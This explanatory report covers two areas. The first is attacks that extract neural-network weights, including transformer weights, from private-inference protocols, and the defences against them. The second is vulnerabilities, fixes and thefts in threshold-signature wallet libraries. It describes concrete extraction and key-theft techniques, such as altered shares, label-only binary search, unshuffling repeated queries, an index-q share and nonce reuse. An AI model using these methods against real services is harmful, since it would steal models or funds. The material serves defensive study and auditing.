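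Attackers can also extract weights from an ordinary prediction service by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Lehmkuhl and colleagues needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best such method at the time, published by Carlini and colleagues in 2020. (The slides give 24 as the lower figure.) The number they needed depended on the network's number of parameters (weights and biases), not its depth.

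Sources disagree about how deep the test networks were. According to the slides, they were a hundred times deeper than those in earlier work and had 60 times as many parameters. Chen and Fan list a maximum of ten layers for Muse and four for Carlini's method, which would make Muse's networks only two and a half times as deep.

The attack also recovers the exact weights, which ordinary outputs alone can't reveal. In the small network, Bob could double the first neuron's weight and bias to get 6x − 8 and halve its output weight to 1 without changing any output, so an ordinary user couldn't tell the two networks apart. Alice added exactly 1 after the ReLU and saw the output rise by 2, so she knows the output weight is 2. For a thief who only wants a working copy, exact weights probably matter less than the saving in queries, since both networks make the same predictions.

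### When the server returns only a label

An image classifier calculates a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog", and picks the class with the highest score. The attack in *Muse* needs the scores. Chen and Fan developed an attack that works even if Bob returns only the winning label.

Alice first adjusts her offsets until two classes are almost tied, so that a small change anywhere in the network is likely to break the tie. To find a neuron's value, she subtracts a number from it before ReLU and adds the same number back afterwards. Suppose the value is 3. If she subtracts 2, ReLU leaves 1, and adding 2 restores the 3, so the tie remains. If she subtracts 4, ReLU turns −1 into 0, and adding 4 gives 4 instead of 3, which breaks the tie. The tie breaks once the number she subtracts exceeds the neuron's value, so she can find that value by binary search. Once she knows a linear layer's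 inputs and outputs, she can calculate its weights.

Chen and Fan tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. They needed about 46 queries per parameter, and the weights they recovered were off by about 0.004 percent on average.

| Attack | What the service returns | Greatest depth | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, from ordinary outputs | Scores | 4 layers | About 200 |
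| Lehmkuhl and colleagues, with altered shares | Scores | 10 layers | 1 divided by the number of classes |
| Chen and Fan, with altered shares | Label only | No fixed limit | About 50 |

Muse needs so few queries because every score gives Alice another equation. ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes, so if Muse's rate held for a network this deep, about 12,000 queries would be enough. With labels alone, Alice needs about 540 million. At one query per second, that would take 17 years, but she can attack each layer separately, so she could divide the work among many accounts. Hiding the scores is therefore an easy partial defence for services whose clients don't need them.

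Training a new model on the service's answers is an easier way to imitate the original than any of these attacks, and it often takes less than one query per parameter. The imitation is only approximate, but the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the protocol.

### Holding the client to its shares

Lehmkuhl and colleagues also designed a protocol, likewise called Muse, that assumes a malicious client but a semi-honest server. It extends Delphi, which does most of its cryptographic work in a preparation phase before the client's input arrives.

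Muse attaches a MAC to Alice's share of each linear layer. Bob knows the MAC key, whereas in SPDZ nobody does. Alice doesn't know the key, so if she alters her share, she can't adjust the MAC to match.

The protocol must also stop Alice from entering a different share into the ReLU computation. Bob prepares a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of the computation that Alice can run only with the secret label for each bit of her input. Delphi delivers the labels by oblivious transfer, which gives Alice the labels for whatever bits she requests. Muse instead uses a small secure computation that checks her share and releases the labels only if the share is valid.

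Once the input arrives, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. It is 13 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that resist malicious clients. The preparation phase adds more overhead. On a small image classifier, it takes about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's and sends about 20 times as much data, according to the slides. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) puts both the computation and the communication of Muse at no less than 15 times Delphi's. Judging by the slides, this is roughly right for data but too high for time.

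The published code is a research prototype. Its project page, mc2-project's *Muse*, warns that some components needed for full security are incomplete and that the code should not be used in production.

Later protocols were more efficient. Almost 99 percent of Muse's communication came from the nonlinear layers, so Chandran, Gupta and colleagues redesigned that part in *SIMC*. According to Xu and colleagues, SIMC cut ReLU's communication by a factor of about 30 and made the whole protocol at least four times faster. Xu and colleagues' own version is another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster. It uses a garbled circuit only to test the sign of each number, and a more efficient method for ReLU's multiplication by 0 or 1. But some of the gain comes from faster encrypted arithmetic, which could presumably speed up semi-honest protocols too.

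Another defence is to remove Alice's turns. If Bob can run the whole network on her encrypted input, she has no intermediate shares to alter. This requires fully homomorphic encryption, which supports any computation on ciphertexts. Chen and Fan note that the faster versions can handle only three or four layers before they need a computationally heavy step to refresh the ciphertexts. *MOAI* (2026), cited in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), proposes a non-interactive design of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

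Neither defence limits what Alice can learn from correct outputs. Xue and colleagues show how a client can fool a face-recognition system by changing an image slightly, checking the scores, and keeping each change that helps. They call this client malicious, but the attack only requires choosing inputs, so a MAC on Alice's shares would not stop it. They recommend adding noise to the network's last layers, which in their tests reduced the attack's success rate by about 92 percent.

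Private inference can make extraction from ordinary outputs easier. The protocols store fractions as whole numbers of limited size, and a value that grows too large wraps around, as in Paillier encryption. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, found that this wraparound causes sudden jumps in the output, and used the jumps to recover every parameter of networks that had been harder to attack because their nonlinear functions are smooth.

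### The adversary in language-model systems

Semi-honest security is still the usual assumption for language models. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, says it suits parties who already have some trust in each other. The survey acknowledges that existing systems are less resistant to malicious attacks, but argues that if a party deviates, for example by refusing to send data, the inference fails and the data stays private. This is true of a party that stops sending messages, but one that sends altered messages can extract the weights, as Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed in 2021.

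*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) presents a two-party text-generation system that assumes a semi-honest adversary. Language models often use smoother functions than ReLU, but these may not protect them from a client that breaks the protocol. Chen and Fan expect their method to work on functions that are linear over only part of their range, because the client can shift values into that part.

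In *SecureRouter* (2026), the client splits its input between two or more servers, which run the model together. The client takes no part in computing the layers, so it can't carry out the attack from *Muse*. But both the client and the model's owner have to trust the servers not to collude.

Some recent systems do assume malicious parties. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party system for large transformers. *SMASH* (2026) presents another maliciously secure system and reports that earlier ones suffer a "performance collapse" on large models, mainly because of the communication that nonlinear steps require. *SONNI* describes another model-stealing attack, Silver Platter, and proposes a protocol for cases where both client and server may be dishonest.

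The overhead of malicious security depends on the computation and the number of honest parties. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used MP-SPDZ to time comparisons, sorting and two kinds of multiplication under a range of protocols and network speeds. Protocols that tolerate a malicious majority can be limited by bandwidth unless the computation is mostly arithmetic. Protocols that assume an honest majority scale better as the number of parties grows. Transformers do a lot of arithmetic, but their nonlinear steps also need comparisons, which may be why designers of maliciously secure systems use three or more parties.

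Even semi-honest protocols are slow for language models. According to *SecureRouter*, BERT, a small language model from 2018, normally runs in under a second but can take more than a minute under MPC. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, report that PUMA, a semi-honest system, needs about five minutes per token, or word fragment, and that most tests use models no larger than BERT. They also found that customers cannot adopt any of these protections on their own, because the provider must run the protocol too.

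### Weights from shuffled values

Some systems save time by letting the client, Alice, compute the nonlinear steps without encryption, since these steps account for 75 to 90 percent of the delay in private transformer inference. She then sees the inputs and outputs of each linear layer, from which she could calculate the weights. To prevent this, Bob shuffles each list of values before she sees it and restores the order afterwards. A list of 100 values has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so Alice has no realistic chance of guessing the right one.

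*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Alice can recover the weights without guessing how the values were shuffled. She sends the same prompt many times. The protocol rounds numbers at random, so the values differ a little each time. If she sees 0.91, −0.35 and 0.12 in one list and 0.120004, 0.910004 and −0.349996 in the next, she can match them up. Once she has put enough lists into the same order, she can solve for the weights. She still doesn't know the original order of the neurons, but the network works equally well in any consistent order.

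Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small open models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, using about 33,000 and 49,000 queries respectively. The copies were much worse at predicting text than the originals, but were nearly as good after at most six minutes of further training. At ordinary commercial prices, the queries for each model would cost less than a dollar. A private service would probably charge more, since each query takes far more computation. The number of queries grows with the width of the model's widest layer, so it doesn't rise in proportion to the total number of parameters. However, the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow.

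Alice follows the protocol throughout this attack, so making her prove that she does would not protect Bob. Li and colleagues ruled out altered shares because they would have made the attack trivial.

*STIP* also relies on secret permutations, in a system designed for production use that involves a model developer, a cloud server and the data owner. It describes encryption and MPC as too slow for large models in real time. The attack by Li and colleagues may not work in this three-party arrangement, but it is a good reason to test the permutations against repeated queries.

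### When semi-honest security is reasonable

Chen and Fan demonstrated their attack on a standard image classifier, and Li and colleagues used open models. Neither team attacked a live service. These tests are weak evidence of how a real service would fare, since systems that take minutes per token probably have few customers for an attacker to hide among.

De Viti and colleagues advise developers to choose a threat model that matches the risk and the delay they can accept. Semi-honest security can be sensible when, for example, a hospital sends scans to a known company, because each side can identify the other, sign a contract, and have auditors inspect the software. Zhou and colleagues note that customers in finance, healthcare and government often already control or audit the environment where a model runs.

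But a contract deters cheating only if someone can detect it. Alice's altered shares look like honest ones, so Bob has to rely on other evidence, such as an unusual number of queries. A limit of a few thousand queries would stop the label-only attack on ResNet-18 long before it finished, but the same limit might not protect a smaller network that returns scores. An audit of the client's software helps only as long as the client keeps running the audited version, and the contract doesn't bind an intruder who takes over the hospital's computer.

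For a small image classifier open to the public, the case for a semi-honest protocol is weak, because a protocol that protects against malicious clients can take as little as twice the time per query. The extra time is harder to accept with language models, where even the semi-honest version may be too slow to use. A provider that still chooses a semi-honest protocol should restrict access to clients it can identify and audit.

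## Patching, auditing and replacing the signing libraries

A threshold wallet is supposed to stay safe even when one of its own signers is dishonest. Researchers showed that many wallets were not safe in that case, and the companies had to repair software that was already securing money. Much of this software was based on tss-lib, an open-source library published by Binance. THORChain, Threshold Network, Swingby, io.finnet and others each maintained their own fork, so a fix to tss-lib protected their users only after someone had applied it to the fork.

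### Five years of fixes to tss-lib

Binance hired Kudelski Security to examine the library in 2019. The *tss-lib Security Audit* lists seven issues of medium severity and three of low severity, none of which broke the scheme by itself. For example, the parties did not check the finished signature, so a single party could make the group produce an invalid signature.

The auditors read the code without running it and compared it with the protocol's paper. This works well for finding departures from the paper but is unlikely to reveal a check that the paper lacks, such as GG18's missing test for small factors. The auditors also reviewed Binance's patches and judged them adequate, including the patch for the ambiguous hash, which was incomplete and left tss-lib open to alpha-shuffle.

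| When | Change to tss-lib | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bob's proof includes his commitment in the hash; parties verify the finished signature | Forged proofs in MtA; invalid signatures |
| Between 2019 and 2021 | Parties prove that their bases are sound | Golden Shoe |
| December 2021 | Parties check share indices modulo q | Secrets handed out as shares |
| By August 2023 | Hashes record lengths and the session; parties prove that their moduli are sound | Alpha-shuffle, copied proofs, the sixteen-signature attack |
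| 2024 | Version 3.0.0 | The last of the three flaws behind the THORChain theft |

### The share index that passed a test for zero

The flaw of 2021 needed no forged proof and hardly any computation. It lay in how the library split secrets.

Earlier examples split a key into numbers that add up to it, so the parties need every share to sign. A wallet in which any two of three parties can sign uses Shamir's secret sharing instead. The secret is the constant term of a random polynomial, and each party's share is the polynomial's value at that party's index. Suppose q is 11, the secret is 7 and the polynomial is 7 + 3x. The parties with indices 1, 2 and 3 get the shares 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11. Any two shares determine the line. The first two differ by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the value at 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. A single share is consistent with every possible secret.

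No party may have the index 0, because the polynomial's value at 0 is the secret. Most libraries number the parties from 1. In tss-lib, each party supplied its own index, and the code checked that it was not 0 without first reducing it modulo q. An attacker could therefore choose q itself, which is 0 modulo q. With q = 11 and the polynomial 7 + 3x, the attacker's share is 7 + 3 · 11 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11, and 7 is the secret.

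During key generation, every party picks a random number and splits it in this way, and the private key is the sum of these numbers. As mpcsec points out, an attacker with an index of q receives all the other parties' numbers and can add them up to get the whole key before the wallet holds any coins.

Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) also describes a way to crash other parties' software. To combine shares, the software divides by the difference between two indices, modulo a number q. If q is 11, Bob's index is 2 and the attacker's is 13, the difference is 0 modulo q and the division is impossible. The 2019 audit had warned about a crash when two indices are equal, and Binance had fixed that case, but the fix missed unequal indices that have the same remainder modulo q. The repaired code reduces every index modulo q, then rejects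 zeros and duplicates.

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to Binance on 21 October 2021 and spent the next six weeks looking for it elsewhere. It found the same mistakes in five other projects and told them on 6 December. Two weeks later, all but Clover Network had patched their code. Binance and Swingby each needed a second patch to correct a bug that followed the first. THORChain responded promptly to this direct warning, but its fork still had none of the 2023 fixes at the time of the 2026 theft.

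Trail of Bits described the danger of index 0 as one of the few well-known weaknesses of secret sharing, and blamed poor documentation. A developer who searched for the verifiable version of Shamir's scheme that these wallets use would find little more than a Wikipedia article and the original 1987 paper.

### Threshold Network's secret repair

Threshold Network runs tBTC, a bridge that lets people use bitcoin on other blockchains. Each tBTC wallet had 100 signers, 51 of whom had to cooperate to sign. On 10 May 2023, Threshold's developers learned that a single signer with a malformed Paillier modulus might be able to take a wallet's key. Rancourt and Luongo write in *BitForge and TSShock* that Fireblocks' report reached the developers through a friendly researcher, and that the cryptographer Dan Boneh confirmed it was genuine.

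The developers first stopped the vulnerable code from running. Users could not yet withdraw bitcoin from tBTC, so the wallets were signing only routine messages to show that the signers were online, and the developers switched these off. They also asked the network's governance to block new wallets. (Rancourt and Luongo write that both measures took effect on 11 May, but their timeline puts the block on new wallets at 15 May.)

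The fork's maintainers considered replacing ECDSA with Schnorr signatures, which they already planned to do, but that would have required moving all the bitcoin to new wallets. Instead, they added the modulus proofs from CGGMP21 to the fork. They had already written most of the code for an earlier research project.

A public patch would have shown attackers where to look while other wallets were still vulnerable. The developers therefore worked in a private copy of the code and included the changes in a release they had already scheduled for a new feature. It went out on 5 June, 26 days after the warning. During this work, one of them noticed the ambiguous hash and copied in a fix that was already public. When Verichains sent Threshold a working TSSHOCK exploit in July, it failed against the software signers were running.

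Trail of Bits began reviewing the patch the day after its release. The company Thesis commissioned the review, and one consultant spent three days on it (Hess, 2023, *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation*). The review covered the changes but not the rest of tss-lib or the GG18 and GG20 protocols. Hess concluded that the patch adequately fixed the flaw, and made four findings.

The most important finding concerned resharing, the procedure for replacing key shares. In tss-lib's final confirmation round, which was meant to prevent the Forget-and-Forgive attack, the patch checked the proof that a modulus has no small factors. An attacker could have sent a good proof to some parties and a bad one to others, so that only some of them switched to their new shares. Thesis added another confirmation round. Hess notes that complete protection requires a consensus procedure for the parties to agree on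 whether resharing succeeded.

Two other findings concerned the proof that one base is a power of the other. This proof is sound only if the bases share no factor with Ñ, which tss-lib did not check. Nobody could exploit this, because the library also required the same proof in the opposite direction. The protocol doesn't need that second proof, so a developer might well have deleted it to save time and made the flaw exploitable. Thesis deleted it and added the missing check at the same time. It also removed a duplicate set of auxiliary parameters that the patch had introduced.

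The first release was incomplete. On 7 June a developer realised that Ñ needed the same proofs as the Paillier modulus, and that resharing needed them too. Threshold released the additional proofs on 20 July.

By then Rancourt and Luongo had lost confidence in Binance's library, tss-lib. They complained of infrequent updates, weak test coverage and improvements that mostly followed vulnerability disclosures. They published their fork and recommended it to other tss-lib users, which gave those users a better-maintained option but also created another copy of the code that will need later fixes.

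### Keys made before the patch

Updated software demands proofs for new keys, but it will go on signing with a malformed modulus that the old version accepted and stored.

Threshold's developers tried to factor all 400 moduli stored in its four wallets. To calibrate the search, they first made 64 bad moduli, each with a 100-bit factor, the largest size that Fireblocks counted as small. A standard program factored half of these within about 18 hours and the slowest in just over five days. The developers then ran the program on each real modulus for a week, using a separate processor core for each, and found no factors.

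The search had about a 1 in 340 chance of missing a 100-bit factor, assuming each moment of searching had the same chance of success. Rancourt and Luongo's test times are consistent with that assumption, because their average and standard deviation are almost equal. Rancourt and Luongo put the length of the search at 4.8 standard deviations above the average, which would make success nearly certain if the times followed a bell curve. That is probably too optimistic, because factoring times vary far more than a bell curve allows.

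But an attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to forge a range proof with a factor that large. The primes an attacker could realistically use are far smaller, and Threshold's week of computation was more than enough to rule them out.

An operator who finds a small factor in a modulus should assume the key has been stolen. Resharing won't help, because the new shares belong to the same private key. The owners have to generate a new key and move the coins to it. If the group has replaced its moduli since creating the wallet, finding no small factors in the current ones doesn't rule out theft, because a thief may have used the old ones.

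Factoring doesn't detect the false bases used in the TSSHOCK attacks either. To rule out c-split, the parties would have to prove again, with a sound proof, that their stored bases are valid, or generate a new key.

### Multiplication by oblivious transfer

Teams that plan to replace a protocol can be tempted to leave the old one unpatched. THORChain kept running GG20 without the available fixes while it waited for a custom version of DKLS. Threshold, by contrast, patched GG18 even though it planned to abandon that protocol.

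In the oblivious transfer that DKLS uses, Bob offers two messages and Alice secretly picks one. Suppose Alice holds 5, which is 101 in binary, Bob holds 7, and q is 11. For each of Alice's bits, Bob picks a random mask and offers two messages, the mask alone and the mask plus 7 times that bit's place value.

| Alice's bit | Position worth | Bob's message for 0 | Bob's message for 1, modulo 11 | Alice receives |
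|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 + 14 = 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 + 28 = 10 | 10 |

Alice adds up what she received and gets 29, or 7 modulo 11. Bob adds up his masks and takes the negative, −16, or 6 modulo 11. Their results add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11, as is the product 5 · 7 = 35. There is no Paillier modulus to check, but Alice must never see both messages in the same row. If she saw both in the first row, she could subtract 3 from 10 and get Bob's secret, 7.

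Multiplying 256-bit numbers takes hundreds of these transfers, and each needs slow public-key cryptography. The parties therefore perform a small number, typically 128, when they set up the wallet, and later use fast hashing to generate as many more as they need. This technique is called OT extension. The roles are reversed during setup, so Bob chooses, and he keeps his 128 choices as a string of secret bits.

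When they sign, Alice sends one column of data for each of Bob's secret bits. Every column should encode the same list of her choices. Bob runs a consistency check, but a column's list drops out of his calculation if the matching bit is 0. If Alice alters a single column, the check therefore passes when that bit is 0 and fails when it is 1.

The designers of OT extension knew about this leak and chose parameters so that Alice cannot learn enough in one run to do harm. But signing protocols reuse the setup for every signature, which is safe only if nobody cheats. In 2023, Trail of Bits found a wallet implementation that kept using the same setup after failed checks. Alice could collect all of Bob's bits over many sessions, then unlock both messages in every row and calculate his share of the nonce. In a two-party wallet, that share and one valid signature are enough to recover the private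 key.

Taurus' library had the same problem. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Taurus multi-party-sig has OT-based ECDSA protocol implementation flaws*, comments in the code suggested that developers could reuse the setup, until Coinbase researchers reported that each reuse could leak a bit.

After a failed check, the parties discard the setup they share with the cheating party. This is less drastic than the permanent lock that Lindell17 requires. Their key shares remain valid, and a new setup has new secret bits. But the software must first make clear what happened. Trail of Bits found that most public OT-extension libraries report something like "correlation check failed" without advising what to do next. Only one warned that the failure might be an attack and that the user should not run the protocol again.

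Silence Laboratories, whose DKLS software BitGo later adopted, had made a related mistake. Trail of Bits' *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard Security Assessment* (2024), which covers a review that began in November 2023, reports that a failed check crashed the program without identifying the party responsible. mpcsec reproduces this finding. A wallet company that retried after the crash would leak more bits. One that treated the crash as an attack and destroyed the key share would let anyone able to trigger the crash destroy other people's keys. The corrected software returns an error that names the party to exclude.

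The reviewers were much less worried about timing leaks, in which the code's running time reveals secrets. Trail of Bits' *What we learned reviewing one of the first DKLs23 libraries* (2025) mentions one function whose timing depended on a secret value and describes a practical attack as difficult, if not infeasible. Silence Laboratories patched it anyway. Trail of Bits considers systems based on oblivious transfer, once protected against selective aborts, less error-prone than those based on Paillier. The wallet cases support this view, since a Paillier wallet can lose its key through a bad modulus, a false base, a badly sized mask or a forged range proof.

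Schnorr signatures avoid the multiplication, and Bitcoin has accepted them since November 2021. But any threshold wallet still has to generate a key, and a malicious party can interfere with that step too. If every party's polynomial is a straight line, so is their sum, and two shares recover the key. A party that adds an x² term turns the sum into a curve, which takes three shares to determine. In a larger wallet, the attacker could add so many terms that the honest parties together could no longer sign. The defence is to check the length of each polynomial. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) explains that its reviewers noticed the danger because one company, Chainflip, had avoided it. They then looked at other implementations and made ten separate disclosures. One Schnorr library took seven months to add the check.

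### A shared record of mistakes

These discoveries were scattered across audits, advisories and project notes. At a workshop in 2025, practitioners agreed to collect them, and mpcsec.org opened on 25 May 2026, ten days after the THORChain theft. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* (2026) presents the site as a guide that explains each mistake, its consequences and how to avoid it, with code from real libraries. The guide has six categories for the ways protocols fail and a separate one for the cryptographic building blocks they use.

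| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Input validation | tss-lib accepted a share index of q |
| Context binding | tss-lib accepted a Schnorr proof copied from another party |
| Concurrency and state | MP-SPDZ ran several checks at once with the same MAC key |
| Insecure subprotocols | Axelar's software took the sender's identity from a field that the sender could forge |
| Failure recovery | Silence Laboratories' library crashed without identifying the cheat |
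| Adaptive inputs | Parties in Drand, a service for public random numbers, could choose their part of a key after seeing the others' |
| Cryptographic primitives | Wallets accepted Paillier moduli with small factors |

Some of the mistakes happen when people operate the software, where an audit of the code might miss them. For example, some wallets prepare nonces in advance and delete each one after use. If an operator restores the database from a backup, a used nonce can come back. Two signatures with the same nonce k satisfy

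s₁ − s₂ = k⁻¹(H(m₁) − H(m₂)) mod q

and k is the only unknown, so anyone who sees both signatures can calculate it and then the private key. According to mpcsec, the company Blockdaemon tells its customers to delete all prepared nonces before making a backup or after restoring one.

A month after the launch, zkSecurity's *New on mpcsec.org* (2026) announced a searchable bug tracker that links real incidents to these general patterns, and templates for adding more. Auditors will probably find many more bugs to add. In February 2026, Trail of Bits (2026) reported nine issues in another project's key-generation code, including a reused value that allowed replay attacks and a failure to check new members' polynomials.

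The guide also includes a file of instructions for language models that help review code. zkSecurity gives no figures for how many bugs models find with it. The file should help most with familiar mistakes, such as comparing a value with zero before reducing it modulo q, because new combinations, like the one in the THORChain theft, are harder to put on a checklist.

### Chainflip: stolen shares

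On 21 November 2026 a thief took about $12.6 million in bitcoin, ether and two dollar-backed coins from Chainflip, a service that exchanges coins between blockchains. As at THORChain, the thief had registered as a validator and made valid signatures outside the network. But as far as Chainflip has established, the cause was a break-in, not a flaw in the signing protocol.

Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker registered the day before with the minimum stake and never joined the group that holds the keys. Registering was enough to connect to the validators' machines. The attacker apparently used this connection to exploit a memory-safety flaw in a third-party networking library, run code on those machines and copy the key shares stored there. Chainflip says the investigation is continuing and not every step has been confirmed.

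White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that signing required 100 of Chainflip's 150 validators. By Chainflip's account, the thief therefore needed about 100 shares, whereas the THORChain thief needed only one and extracted the rest through the protocol. A threshold scheme offers no protection once an attacker holds enough shares, so neither better zero-knowledge proofs nor a switch to DKLS would have prevented the Chainflip theft.

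A high threshold is a strong defence if an attacker has to break into each machine in a different way, but a much weaker one if all the machines run the same software and accept connections from the same stranger. Keeping shares in protected hardware would make them harder to copy, although an intruder who controls enough machines might still be able to make them sign. Trail of Bits' *threshold signatures* recommends such hardware as an extra layer, not a replacement for a sound protocol. BitGo's protocol had leaked the share even though a hardware module held it.

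Chainflip's monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft. It was still being tested and had raised false alarms, so it did not alert anyone directly. 52 minutes passed before a team member noticed, and by then the thief had also emptied the Ethereum vault.

The validators had switched to new keys by 08:21, but according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the thief used the old key to take another 10.48 bitcoin three hours later. Bitcoin stays under the key that received it until someone moves it, so the new keys protected future deposits, but anyone who held the stolen shares could still spend the coins left at the old address.
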